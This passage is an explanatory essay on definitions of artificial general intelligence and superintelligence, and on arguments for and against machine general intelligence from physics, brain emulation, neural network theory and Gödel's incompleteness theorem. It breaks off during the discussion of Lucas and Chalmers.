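# Can a machine exceed every human ability, and can silicon be generally intelligent?

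## What "exceeding every human ability" and "impossible" mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for a machine that matches humans across a wide range of cognitive abilities. Mark Gubrud used the phrase in 1997, in an article on military technology. Shane Legg, who did not know of the article, coined it again in 2001 for the title of a book by Ben Goertzel, as Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recount in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. It caught on among computer scientists who felt that their field had shrunk to single tasks such as chess, according to the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*

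Some writers expect machines that surpass the best humans at everything. Others hold the impossibility thesis, that no computer can be generally intelligent. Both could be wrong, because a computer could be generally intelligent and still lose to the best humans at a fair number of things. Much also depends on what each side means by "every", "human" and "impossible", which writers on both sides use loosely.

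### Scales that run past the human level

In *Kinds of Minds*, a chapter of *Beyond AI*, J. Storrs Hall names the stages of machine intelligence with Greek prefixes. Hypohuman AI is below human ability and under human rule, like most of Isaac Asimov's robots. Diahuman AI is crossing the range of human intelligence. Hall avoids calling this stage "human-equivalent" because machines do not cross the range in every ability at once. When he wrote, chess programs had already passed it, while machine reading and writing had not yet reached it. He sees the core of this stage as the arrival of machines that learn by themselves and eventually decide what they need to learn.

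Epihuman AI is just above the range of individual human ability. Hall compares it to the ten smartest people you know, stripped of their egos and copied a hundred times, so that a thousand very bright people work on one project. He also compares it to one very bright person given a thousand times as long for any task. Such a machine would read a book in a second with full comprehension and finish a college course in ten minutes. It could substitute for a fairly large company or a whole academic field.

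Hall got his factor of a thousand by assuming ten years of Moore's law, the long improvement in computer hardware, with unchanged software. That now looks generous, because the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) puts the hardware gain for the same money at a factor of about 1.5 a year, which compounds to about 58 in a decade. Including better algorithms raises the report's estimate for a fixed workload to about a million.

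Hyperhuman AI, the top level of the scale, is a thousand tightly integrated epihuman AIs, equivalent by headcount to a million very bright people. Hall expected such a machine to outperform the human scientific community at any task, understand all scientific knowledge as one whole, and produce on the scale of the human race.

Researchers mostly write "superhuman" or "superintelligence" rather than "hyperhuman". Hall wanted to avoid "superhuman" because it has too many other meanings. "Hyperhuman" is still useful in a weaker sense than his, for a system that matches or exceeds the best human at every ability in a stated set. That sense concerns how the system ranks against people, whereas Hall's models mostly concern how much work it can do. An epihuman AI on Hall's recipe could do the work of a research institute and still sing worse than a decent tenor, because a thousand copies of ten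 clever people may not include anyone who can sing.

The best-known scale measures rank. *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper usually called "Levels of AGI", grades a system on how well it performs compared with people and on whether it does so on a narrow task or in general.

| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example when the authors wrote |
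|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | SHRDLU, an early rule-based program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | None |
| 4. Exceptional (at first "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than 100% of humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None; this would be artificial superintelligence (ASI) |

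The bottom right cell is weaker than "exceeding every human ability", because a general rating requires the stated performance only on *most* cognitive tasks. Morris and colleagues decline to specify the share, but they expect it to be very high and probably below 100%, since individual humans' abilities are uneven too. Some person could therefore still beat a Level 5 machine at a few things. The top level also covers abilities no human has, such as talking with animals, because a machine with such an ability would by definition outperform everyone at it.

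Genewein and colleagues set a higher bar for ASI. They define AGI as roughly as intelligent as one median human, and ASI as able to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks and domains of human activity. For scale, they imagine tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. An ASI would reliably outperform that group, and in perhaps a tenth of the time. Measured by headcount, this standard falls somewhere between those for Hall's epihuman and hyperhuman machines.

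The definition fixes the experts' equipment at 2010 because humans become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard would otherwise rise every year. In the extreme case, the experts could always match an ASI by building one and asking it. The report also describes a stricter test, which it does not adopt, where a system counts as ASI when adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. An ASI under the report's definition is still neither omniscient nor omnipotent. It stays within the limits of physics and computation, and below the theoretical ceiling that the report calls Universal AI.

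### Four things every definition has to settle

An endpoint definition states what must be true before AGI, or something stronger, counts as reached. It should specify which humans the machine competes with, at which abilities, whether it must already perform a task or only be able to learn it, and at what cost. Leaving one of these out is usually a mistake, because readers will fill the gap in different ways. The table compares three of the definitions above and below with two others, one from *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, part of the online essay Keep the Future Human, and one from *AGI*, a short briefing by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities.

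| Definition | Which humans | Which abilities | Perform or learn | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Superhuman" general AI, Morris and colleagues | All of them | Most non-physical tasks | Both | No limit |
| ASI, Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Virtually all human activity | Perform | About a tenth of the time |
| AGI, OpenAI's charter of 2018 | "Humans" | Most economically valuable work | Perform | No limit |
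| "Full" AGI, Keep the Future Human | Top experts | Essentially all cognitive tasks | Both | No limit, though the essay expects pay below the minimum wage |
| AGI, METR | Experts | The vast majority of non-physical work, including projects of several months | Perform | No limit |

"AGI" can mean anything from a machine that matches the median person to one that matches the top expert in every field, which no human has ever done. Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, argue that choosing a definition always involves value judgments about which work matters and whose abilities count. They note that the philosopher Nick Bostrom even compares machines with the combined intellect of humanity.

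Even "the median person" can mean different things. The percentiles in the Levels scale refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English prose is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, propose a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. The choice may hardly matter for everyday reasoning, but it matters greatly for programming, because most adults cannot program. A machine that writes mediocre programs would be far above the median of Burnell's sample but below the median of adults who can program. Genewein and colleagues do not account for this difference when they equate "median human-level" with the Competent level, which refers to skilled adults. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims of AGI, makes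 the related criticism that the link between percentiles and levels needs more specification.

Even a representative sample cannot show that a machine is better than 100% of humans. A few thousand volunteers will almost certainly not include the world's best mathematician, for example. Burnell and colleagues treat the 99th percentile of their sample as a strong result and the sample's best score as a somewhat stronger one, but they warn that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. Showing that a machine exceeds every human requires finding the best person and arranging a match, as happened with Garry Kasparov and Deep Blue.

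The list of abilities a machine is expected to match has shrunk over time. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics, tell a joke and have a fight. A later test, often credited to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires the machine to make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Mitchell told Scientific American that common definitions dropped physical abilities once it became obvious that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Morris and colleagues say physical skill adds to a system's generality but is not required for AGI. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues find this exclusion mysterious, since physical tasks seem no harder to measure than mental ones. A machine that meets such a definition may still be unable to do physical tasks, so it would be wrong to say that it has matched or exceeded "every human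 ability".

A list based on paid work is different again. It includes plumbing, at least in principle, but leaves out much of what people do for friends and children. Psychologists list faculties instead. Burnell and colleagues name ten, including memory, reasoning, attention and social cognition, and want a separate score for each. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) also has ten components, but each counts for 10% of a total score, with 100% as AGI. A system with full marks in nine components and zero in the tenth would score 90%, which sounds close to AGI even though the system might be unable to remember the previous day. Burnell and colleagues would call the same system significantly weak.

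Generality may also need grading. In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) grade it in steps, one of which is success across most human cognitive task domains. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that they object to the Levels scale, which distinguishes only "narrow" from "general".

Whether AGI looks possible can depend on the difference between performing a task and being able to learn it. The philosopher Justin Smith-Ruiu publicly changed his mind over this distinction. In The Hinternet's *AGI Is Impossible* (2025), he began with a common definition of AGI as a system "capable of performing any intellectual task that a human can do". One such task is speaking Karakalpak, as about 870,000 people in a province of Uzbekistan do. In March 2025 ChatGPT was poor at analysing Karakalpak sentences and sometimes offered him Turkish instead.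 Even if engineers fixed that, Karakalpak shades into neighbouring languages, so some village would speak a variety the improved system didn't know, and in some family twin boys would call cows "bows" to annoy their mother. There is no natural list of human tasks, so engineers would have no natural point at which to stop adding them. Smith-Ruiu concluded that AGI is either out of reach or an arbitrary announcement about which tasks count.

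Readers objected, and in a follow-up for The Hinternet he conceded that defenders of AGI never mean this. He wrote that they should ask only that the machine be "capable in principle of learning" whatever intellectual tasks people can master. It need not already know Karakalpak, but it must be able to do what a human linguist does on first encountering the language, which is to analyse its sounds and grammar, make educated guesses about the syntax, and learn to converse. He also admitted that he had dropped the word "intellectual" halfway through his argument, which allowed him to use the example of the twins. He still thinks that talk of AGI reduces human life to the sort of thing office workers do at a desk.

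The revision removes most of the force of the argument from the endless list, because a system that can learn does not need to start with every ability on it. Nobody speaks every language, so by the original formula no human is generally intelligent. A visiting linguist would not understand the twins' joke until somebody explained it. The first essay anticipated a similar reply, that engineers could quickly reconfigure the system for the village. Smith-Ruiu answered that a system with only English would then already count as AGI, since engineers could reconfigure it for Russian. That is a good answer if engineers do the reconfiguring, but it fails if the system does it unaided.

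"Capable in principle of learning" sets no limit on time or money. A machine would qualify even if learning Karakalpak took it a century of training or cost a billion dollars a sentence. Morris and colleagues define AGI by potential rather than deployment, because laws and social habits can hold back a machine that is technically able to do a job. Burnell and colleagues measure speed separately from the ten faculties, and note that a system that fixes a bug in one minute is much more useful than one that needs six hours.

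Costs also fall quickly enough to change the answer within a few years. If they fall by a factor of four each year, a rate Genewein and colleagues treat as conservative, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The same machine could therefore meet a definition without a price limit earlier than it meets one with a limit.

### Ability, understanding and consciousness

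These definitions concern what a machine can do. Morris and colleagues make this their first principle, so an AGI need not be conscious, or think or understand as humans do. They chose it partly because scientists have no agreed way to tell whether a machine is conscious. The philosopher John Searle used "strong AI" for a different claim, that a suitably programmed computer literally understands, and he argued against it with his Chinese room argument.

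A proof that no computer is conscious would therefore leave open whether a computer could outperform every human mathematician. To turn it into an argument against AGI in the sense of ability, someone would have to name a task and claim that it cannot be done without consciousness. That claim might be true. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues argue that whether human-like results require human-like processes is an empirical question, and that settling such questions by definition is bad practice. Their point applies equally to definitions of AGI that require consciousness.

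### Algorithms, Turing machines and the Church-Turing thesis

Several arguments for and against AGI rest on the theory of computation. An algorithm (logicians say "effective method") is a finite set of exact instructions that gives the desired result in finitely many steps, and that a person could follow with pencil and paper, without insight or ingenuity. In 1936 Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that works like such a person. It reads and writes symbols on the squares of a tape, and a finite set of rules determines each move from its current state and the symbol in front of it. The Church-Turing thesis, named after Turing and the logician Alonzo Church, holds that a Turing machine can carry out every effective method. The usual view is that nobody can prove this formally, because "effective" is an informal notion, but the evidence for it is strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia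 of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, a Turing machine can compute every effectively calculable function that anyone has checked, and very different attempts to define effective calculability exactly all pick out the same class of functions.

The Church–Turing thesis is about people who calculate by rote. It does not imply that a brain works by rote, or that a Turing machine can reproduce whatever a brain does. Piccinini (2007), in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*, examines the most prominent arguments from the thesis to a computational theory of mind and finds them unsound. An argument from the thesis to thinking machines needs a further premise about brains or physics. The thesis also does not support the claim that machines cannot think, because it does not specify anything that humans can do and machines cannot.

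### Four senses of "impossible"

Something is logically impossible if supposing it leads to a contradiction. For example, Turing proved in 1936 that no Turing machine can take an arbitrary formula of first-order predicate logic, a standard formal language for mathematical reasoning, and always report after finitely many steps whether the formula is provable. Faster chips don't change this result. A Turing machine can still prove every formula that is provable in that system, but it may search forever when given an unprovable one. People tend to forget that a logical argument against AGI must also show that humans can do what is impossible for the machine.

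Physical impossibility is weaker. A signal that travels faster than light involves no contradiction, but the laws of nature forbid it. Those laws also limit what any computer can do, through heat, energy and distance. They limit brains too, so showing that silicon has limits proves little unless those limits lie below what neurons already achieve.

Other tasks are impossible in practice with known methods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the truth table, a mechanical test of whether a formula of simple propositional logic is true in every case. The test always works in principle, but the table doubles in length with every added variable. With 100 variables it has about 10^30 rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would need some 40 trillion years. This kind of impossibility depends on the methods known at the time, and a better method can remove it for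 the cases people care about.

William Rapaport brings that charge against Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, who argue in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023) that AGI cannot succeed because nobody can perfectly model the human neurocognitive system. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), Rapaport replies that they show only a practical impossibility with current mathematical techniques, and that a machine may not need a perfect model. If he is right about the first point, their argument does not justify the word "never" in their title.

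The last sense is impossibility by definition. If AGI must already perform every task on an endless list, as in Smith-Ruiu's first essay, no system will qualify, and no experiment is needed to show this. Under his revised wording, the same machine could qualify. A definition can also imply that AGI already exists. In 2023 Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig took generality to be the key property of AGI and concluded that the language models of that year already had it. Morris and colleagues replied that a model that writes code or does mathematics but is not reliably correct is not yet good enough, and put those models at Level 1.

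## The case that a machine could match the human mind

An argument that machines can think because of the Church–Turing thesis also needs a premise about brains or physics. The physicist David Deutsch supplied one in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* (1985) by restating the thesis as a claim about nature. His version, now usually called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, holds that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate "every finitely realizable physical system".

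### The argument from physics

With that principle in hand, the argument is short:

1. The human brain is a finite physical system.
2. A universal computer can simulate every finite physical system.
3. So a universal computer can simulate a human brain.
4. A simulation that gives the same outputs as a brain for the same inputs can do every intellectual task the brain can do.
5. So a computer can do every intellectual task that a human brain can do.

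Deutsch calls a simulation "perfect" if no experiment on inputs and outputs could distinguish the computer from the original. If the original behaves randomly, the computer must produce the same outcomes with the same probabilities. He says a machine operates by "finite means" if, at each step, only a finite part of it changes, the change depends only on the state of a finite part, and a finite rule specifies the change.

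An ordinary Turing machine fails this test in classical physics. Classical quantities vary continuously, so even a pendulum has more possible states than a Turing machine has finite inputs. Deutsch therefore described a universal quantum computer and showed that it can perfectly simulate any system with a finite-dimensional state space, including systems that keep exchanging energy with their surroundings, as brains do.

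This probably doesn't mean that AGI needs a quantum computer. Deutsch's machine can't compute any function on whole numbers that a Turing machine can't. An ordinary computer can also calculate a quantum computer's outcome probabilities to any desired precision by multiplying matrices, though often far more slowly. So the argument applies to silicon only if a close approximation is good enough. That seems reasonable, since people stay intelligent when their brains warm up by a tenth of a degree.

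Whether a brain is finite in the required sense depends on physics that is still incomplete. Deutsch cites a result from the theory of black holes that a system inside a surface of area A has at most exp(Ac³/4ħG) distinguishable states, where c is the speed of light, ħ the reduced Planck constant and G the gravitational constant. For a sphere with a radius of 10 cm, roughly the size of a head, the limit is a number with about 5 × 10^67 digits. By this result, the brain is finite in the required sense, but nobody could build a computer that goes through those states one by one.

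A simulation of intellectual work can produce real results because those results are information. This is a reply to the objection to premise 4 that a simulation lacks the effects of the real thing, as a simulated storm gets nothing wet. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) gives the example of a program that composes in the style of Bach. The program writes real music, whatever the quality, though this doesn't settle whether it understands the music.

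### Emulating a whole brain

Simulating every particle in a brain would be extremely wasteful, so researchers who want to copy one aim to model it at a coarser level, such as cells or molecules. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail, building a software model of its structure, and running the model on suitable hardware, where it should behave in essentially the same way as the original.

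*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation, which reproduces the internal causes of behaviour, from a simulation, which reproduces only the outward results. It gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that it had none.

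The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, uses emulation in an argument for AI, by which he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human:

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. Humans will be able to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "defeaters" are things like disasters, lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers supports the first premise with the biological observation that every organ appears to consist of parts that obey laws. The third premise is nearly true by definition, because he measures intelligence by behaviour in this argument.

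Some critics deny that a computer could emulate the brain. Roger Penrose, for example, holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. Chalmers replies that an AI need not be a computer, since engineers could build a device that exploits the same processes. His reply supports the claim that some machine could match the mind, but it does not answer the impossibility thesis, which is about computers. Chalmers thinks the main remaining objection is that something nonphysical directs the brain and that no one can emulate it. He sees little evidence for that view but does not regard the matter as settled.

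Most of the uncertainty is in the second premise. Sandberg and Bostrom acknowledge that physical computability does not show that the computation is feasible. But they do remove one apparent obstacle, that nobody understands how a brain produces intelligence. An emulator needs a database of the brain's parts and the local rules for how each part changes, but no theory of what the whole is doing. Similarly, software can emulate an old computer's processor and memory without modelling the electronics inside each component.

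Getting the database is harder. Researchers published the first wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but current models reproduce only some of the worm's behaviours. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, complete maps of the synapses (the junctions between neurons) exist only for small animals such as worms and fruit flies. In mice, the largest densely reconstructed piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human sample is about the same size, or 0.00007% of the brain, and people have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells. Images of an entire human brain in similar detail would fill at least 2 zettabytes, or two billion terabytes.

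The cost of mapping a neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the first worm to about $100 for recent work on larval zebrafish. Even at $100 each, mapping the 86 billion neurons of a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are harder to trace.

A wiring map alone is also not enough to emulate a brain. A map from an electron microscope shows little about the receptors and other molecules that determine how strongly one neuron affects another. Recordings of living brains could fill some of the gaps, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of the neurons of any animal at once, even in the worm. Zanichelli and colleagues expect this to remain extremely hard in mammals for physical reasons. Mapping dead tissue has no such limit, because the tissue stays still for as long as the imaging takes. They therefore want researchers to learn in small animals how structure determines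 function, and then apply the result to larger brains. Nobody knows yet which biological details an emulation has to include. These problems make a human emulation look distant, but none of them is a reason to think it will never happen.

### Replacing neurons with chips

A well-known thought experiment avoids scanning the whole brain at once. Surgeons replace one neuron with a chip that responds to every incoming signal exactly as the neuron would have done, then move on to the next:

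1. A neuron affects the rest of the brain only through its responses to what reaches it.
2. A chip could reproduce those responses, including the way they change with experience.
3. If it did, the other neurons would carry on as before, and so would the person's behaviour.
4. Surgeons could repeat the step until no neurons were left.
5. So a brain made of chips could behave as the original did.

If the first two premises are true, ability should not suddenly vanish at any stage. Small errors could add up over billions of replacements, but brains work with noisy parts and survive the loss of some neurons. If every chip is digital, one large computer could in principle run all of them as a single program, so the argument also applies to ordinary computers.

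The second premise is harder to satisfy than it may seem, because neurons release chemicals, respond to hormones, and grow and prune connections. The first chip would therefore need a supply of chemicals to release. This supply becomes less necessary as chips replace the neighbouring neurons, because chips can exchange the same information electronically. Glial cells, the brain's non-neuronal cells, may need replacing as well. The argument assumes that engineers can copy each part, so it cannot prove that they can. However, a critic who rejects the argument on these grounds must explain which part cannot be copied and why.

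Chalmers discusses a related but more practical idea, implants that replace or extend mechanisms in the brain. He suspects that such enhancement would eventually either eliminate the biological core or be replaced by entirely new systems.

### One function in different materials

Replacing neurons with chips makes sense only if physically different systems can carry out the same mental function, a view philosophers call multiple realizability. Addition is an easy case, since people do it with neurons and calculators with transistors.

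Rapaport quotes a stranger case, in which visiting extraterrestrials impress everyone with their mathematics and poetry, then turn out to have a mixture of gases instead of brains. It would be odd to conclude that they could not think. The example counts against the claim that thought requires neurons by definition. It is weaker as evidence about silicon, because it assumes that the gases can support thought.

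Rapaport also reports Piccinini's contrary view that the neural level is essential to understanding human cognition. Both views could be right, since a full account of how people remember may have to mention neurons even though a computer remembers the same things in another way. Rapaport adds that if a chemical process turns out to matter, a computer might model the chemistry too. AGI in the sense of ability depends on whether computers can do the tasks by any method, and their success at addition or chess does not show that they can do the rest.

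### What evolution managed

Copying the brain is only one way to use it as evidence. Chalmers also offers an argument from its origin:

1. Evolution produced human-level intelligence.
2. If evolution produced it, humans can produce AI before long.
3. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

Engineers have some foresight, which evolution lacked, so they should be able to produce human-level intelligence much faster than evolution did. They could design a system directly, or use artificial evolution, where a program varies a population of candidate AIs and keeps the better ones. To prevent the objection that evolution relied on a miracle, Chalmers suggests adding to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously".

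The second premise is open to doubt, because evolution may have needed an immensely complex history or enormous luck to produce intelligence. We cannot tell from the human case how much luck was involved, because any species that asks the question will find that intelligence evolved on its planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. This is a serious worry for anyone who plans to rerun evolution on a computer. It is much less serious for design, because someone who studies a finished brain does not have to repeat the accidents that led to it.

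Evolution shows that unintelligent physical processes can produce general intelligence. But evolution worked with living cells, so extending this conclusion to silicon requires either multiple realizability or the physics argument. Chalmers names machine learning as another route to AI, and most current AI development follows it.

### What neural networks can represent

People sometimes cite a machine learning theorem as proof that a network could learn anything. George Cybenko, and separately Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White, published early versions in 1989. By the theorem, a neural network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a closed, bounded set of inputs as closely as desired, provided the layer is large enough.

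In symbols, let σ be any continuous function from numbers to numbers that is not a polynomial. Let K be a compact (closed and bounded) set of inputs, each a list of n numbers, and let f be a continuous function that assigns a list of m numbers to each input. Then for every error ε > 0 there are a number k of hidden units, matrices A and C, and a list of numbers b such that

‖f(x) − g(x)‖ < ε for every x in K, where g(x) = C·σ(Ax + b).

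The matrix A is k × n, the vector b has k entries, the matrix C is m × k, and the network applies σ to each of the k hidden units separately. One example is σ(z) = max(0, z), which is flat up to zero and then rises in a straight line. Ten such units can approximate y = x² between 0 and 1 to within 0.0025 with ten straight segments.

The argument for AGI is that intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, so by the universal approximation theorem a big enough neural network can represent it. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that the theorem has three restrictions.

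The theorem shows that the right A, b and C exist. It does not show that training on finite data will ever find them, which is enough to block the inference, but it doesn't show that training will fail either.

**It covers fixed functions on compact domains.** Landgrebe and Smith contrast this with natural systems, whose domains are open and shifting. The ten-unit network shows why boundaries matter. At x = 10 it outputs 18.1, while the true value is 100, because its last segment continues in a straight line. But human inputs are bounded too. Eyes and ears take in a limited range of signals, and lives end, so one could describe every possible sensory history of up to 120 years as a point in an enormous compact set. However much the world shifts, those histories stay within the set. In practice, though, training examples will cover almost none of it.

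**It presupposes a stable target.** A person may answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, so there may be no fixed function from questions to answers. Landgrebe and Smith connect this with non-ergodicity, where the average over one long history can differ from the average across many possible histories. The argument can be repaired by counting the person's whole past as part of the input and letting the output be a set of probabilities. If fixed physical laws govern the brain, that larger function need not change from day to day. Trying to write it down would be hopeless, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that anyone could.

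Landgrebe and Smith accept that the theorem shows representational capacity is not the bottleneck. A defender of AGI can conclude little more than that from it.

### Three replies to the physics argument

Landgrebe and Smith reject the argument from physics as well, although they are strict materialists and do not claim that the mind is nonphysical.

The first objection is that the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle is a conjecture, and that modern physics offers only very incomplete models of nature. Deutsch agreed that the question "must remain open" until physicists understand the universe better. He compared the principle to the conservation of energy, which no single experiment can refute because it does not specify how to measure energy. A well-tested theory that contradicts such a principle would refute it indirectly. The objection therefore weakens the argument from a proof to a well-supported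 inference. To turn the objection into a case for impossibility, someone would need a well-tested theory of a brain process that no computer can simulate, and incomplete physics does not provide one. The argument also works as long as the principle holds for brains, so problems applying it to black holes might not matter.

The second, much better reply is that even if a computer could run the brain's equations, someone would have to supply them, along with the starting state of roughly 10^26 interacting particles and a description of the surroundings. Landgrebe and Smith say that nobody can obtain these, and at the level of particles they are almost certainly right. But an emulation would model the brain at a coarser level with far fewer parts, since there are about 10^15 particles for every neuron, and it could get information about its surroundings from cameras and microphones. Zanichelli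 and colleagues say it is unresolved whether that coarser level is enough.

The machine also doesn't need to copy a particular person. It could start in some other state and learn, just as a baby can grow up without anyone measuring its brain. Rapaport similarly argues that a machine may not need a perfect model of a human. The second reply is therefore a strong objection to exact copies but a much weaker one to AGI. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that simulability in principle is compatible with their thesis, which is about models that can't be obtained in practice.

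Landgrebe and Smith's last reply is that an exact simulation of one brain would reproduce only one trajectory, or course of events, and would not predict an open environment. This reply fails because a human life is also a single trajectory, and nobody has to forecast the world to be generally intelligent. A running simulation, unlike a recording, would also respond to a new question as the brain would. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human brains respond adequately to non-ergodic situations without preparation, so an exact simulation of a brain ought to have that ability too.

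Chaos in the brain does not rule out emulating it. Sandberg and Bostrom note that even three neurons can behave chaotically, so an emulation would soon diverge from the original. But slightly worse sleep would also change how a person's day went, and Sandberg and Bostrom require only that the emulation behave within the range expected of the original under the same noise.

### Which kinds of impossibility remain

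| Argument | Rules out, if its premises hold | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | Logical and physical impossibility for an idealised computer with unlimited memory | Whether a real computer has enough memory, energy and time; whether anyone can find the program |
| Whole brain emulation | Practical impossibility, but only if the required scans and models become available | Practical impossibility with present methods |
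| Neuron replacement | Physical impossibility for a brain made of suitable chips | Whether anyone can make such chips |
| Multiple realizability | The claim that physics ties mental functions to neurons | Practical impossibility on silicon |
| Evolution | Logical and physical impossibility of general intelligence in a purely physical system | Physical impossibility on silicon; practical impossibility, if luck played a large part |
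| Universal approximation | A mathematical limit on how closely networks can represent continuous functions on compact sets | Physical limits on network size; practical impossibility of learning the right function |

These arguments don't refute the claim that machine intelligence is impossible by definition. Someone who reserves the word "intelligence" for living things can still refuse to apply it to a brain made of chips, even if it does everything the original brain did.

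The objection that such a machine is logically impossible is harder to dismiss, because the physics argument answers it only by assuming that a computer can simulate whatever the brain does. A valid proof that people can do something no Turing machine can do would disprove that assumption. Using Deutsch's quantum computer instead would not avoid the problem, because it computes only the same whole-number functions as a Turing machine.

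## Arguments from Gödel's incompleteness theorem

The best-known attempt to prove that people can do something no Turing machine can starts from a theorem the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The philosopher J. R. Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that the theorem shows human minds are not computers. Gödel drew a more cautious conclusion.

### The theorem

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them, all so exact that a computer can check whether a list of lines is a proof. The system is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is complete if, for every sentence in its language, it proves either the sentence or its negation. Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, mentions that Euclidean geometry has a complete set of axioms. By Gödel's first incompleteness theorem,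 arithmetic has none that a computer could check:

*If a formal system is consistent and contains basic arithmetic, with addition and multiplication of whole numbers, then there is a sentence of arithmetic that it can neither prove nor disprove.*

Gödel's own proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser later removed the extra assumption. The proof works by building a sentence that means "I am not provable in this system", using nothing but statements about numbers:

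1. Give every formula and every proof a code number. Suppose the symbol 0 has the number 1 and the equals sign has the number 2, and use these as powers of successive primes. The formula "0 = 0" then has the code 2¹ × 3² × 5¹ = 90, and anyone can recover the formula by factorising 90.
2. Turn proof-checking into arithmetic. Because checking a proof is mechanical, "y is the code of a proof of the formula with code x" is a relation between two whole numbers, much like "y is a multiple of x". Write it as Proof(x, y). If Proof(x, y) is false for every y, formula x has no proof in the system.
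3. Make a formula refer to itself. Take any formula with a blank for a number, and let n be its code. Let diag(n) be the code of the sentence that results from filling the blank with n. Now let U(x) be the formula "for every y, not Proof(diag(x), y)", and let u be the code of U. Filling the blank in U with u gives the sentence G.

G states that the sentence with code diag(u) has no proof in the system. That sentence is G itself, because diag(u) is the code of the sentence you get by filling the blank in U with u. So G states that G has no proof in the system.

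Suppose the system proved G. The proof would have a code number, and the system could verify by calculation that this number codes a proof of G. The system would then also prove that G has a proof, which contradicts G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore cannot prove G, and since G is the statement that the system cannot prove G, G is true.

The system can carry out that reasoning too. *Penrose's Gödelian Argument* (Feferman, 1995) explains that the system can prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it would prove G, which it can't. So no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

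A sentence that one formal system can't prove may still be provable in a stronger system. For example, Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for arithmetic, can't prove its own consistency, but second-order arithmetic can prove it. Third-order arithmetic can in turn prove the consistency of second-order arithmetic.

### Lucas against the machine

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, argues as follows:

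1. A machine has a finite number of kinds of operation and built-in assumptions, so someone could write them down as the rules and axioms of a formal system.
2. The machine can produce as true only what that system can prove.
3. If the machine is consistent and can do arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
4. A human who follows Gödel's reasoning can see that this sentence is true.
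5. So the human can do something that the machine can't.
6. This holds for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of the human mind.

Adding the missing sentence to the machine as an axiom doesn't help, because the result is a different machine with a new Gödel sentence. If engineers program the machine to keep adding such sentences forever, a finite rule still generates them, so the enlarged machine corresponds to a formal system and has a Gödel sentence. Random choices between permitted steps don't help either, because Lucas considers everything the machine could produce.

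Turing had already discussed this "mathematical objection" in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). In passages that Lucas quotes, Turing points out that people make mistakes too, and that a human who beats one machine has not beaten the rest: "There would be no question of triumphing simultaneously over all machines." Lucas answers that he doesn't need to beat them all at once. He describes a game in which the mechanist must first name a specific machine as the model of the mind. The mechanist loses if a human can always find something, however trivial, that the named machine cannot do.

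Lucas only wants to show that people are different from machines, not that they are generally better, so Turing's reply does not answer him. The problem with Lucas's argument is in step 4.

### Who knows that the machine is consistent?

Gödel's reasoning shows only that G is true *if* the machine is consistent, and the machine can prove this conditional statement too. To assert G outright, the human must also know that the machine is consistent. Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, observes that we should expect this if our own reasoning were a very complicated formal system. We could prove that our own Gödel sentence is true if we are consistent, but we could not establish that we are consistent.

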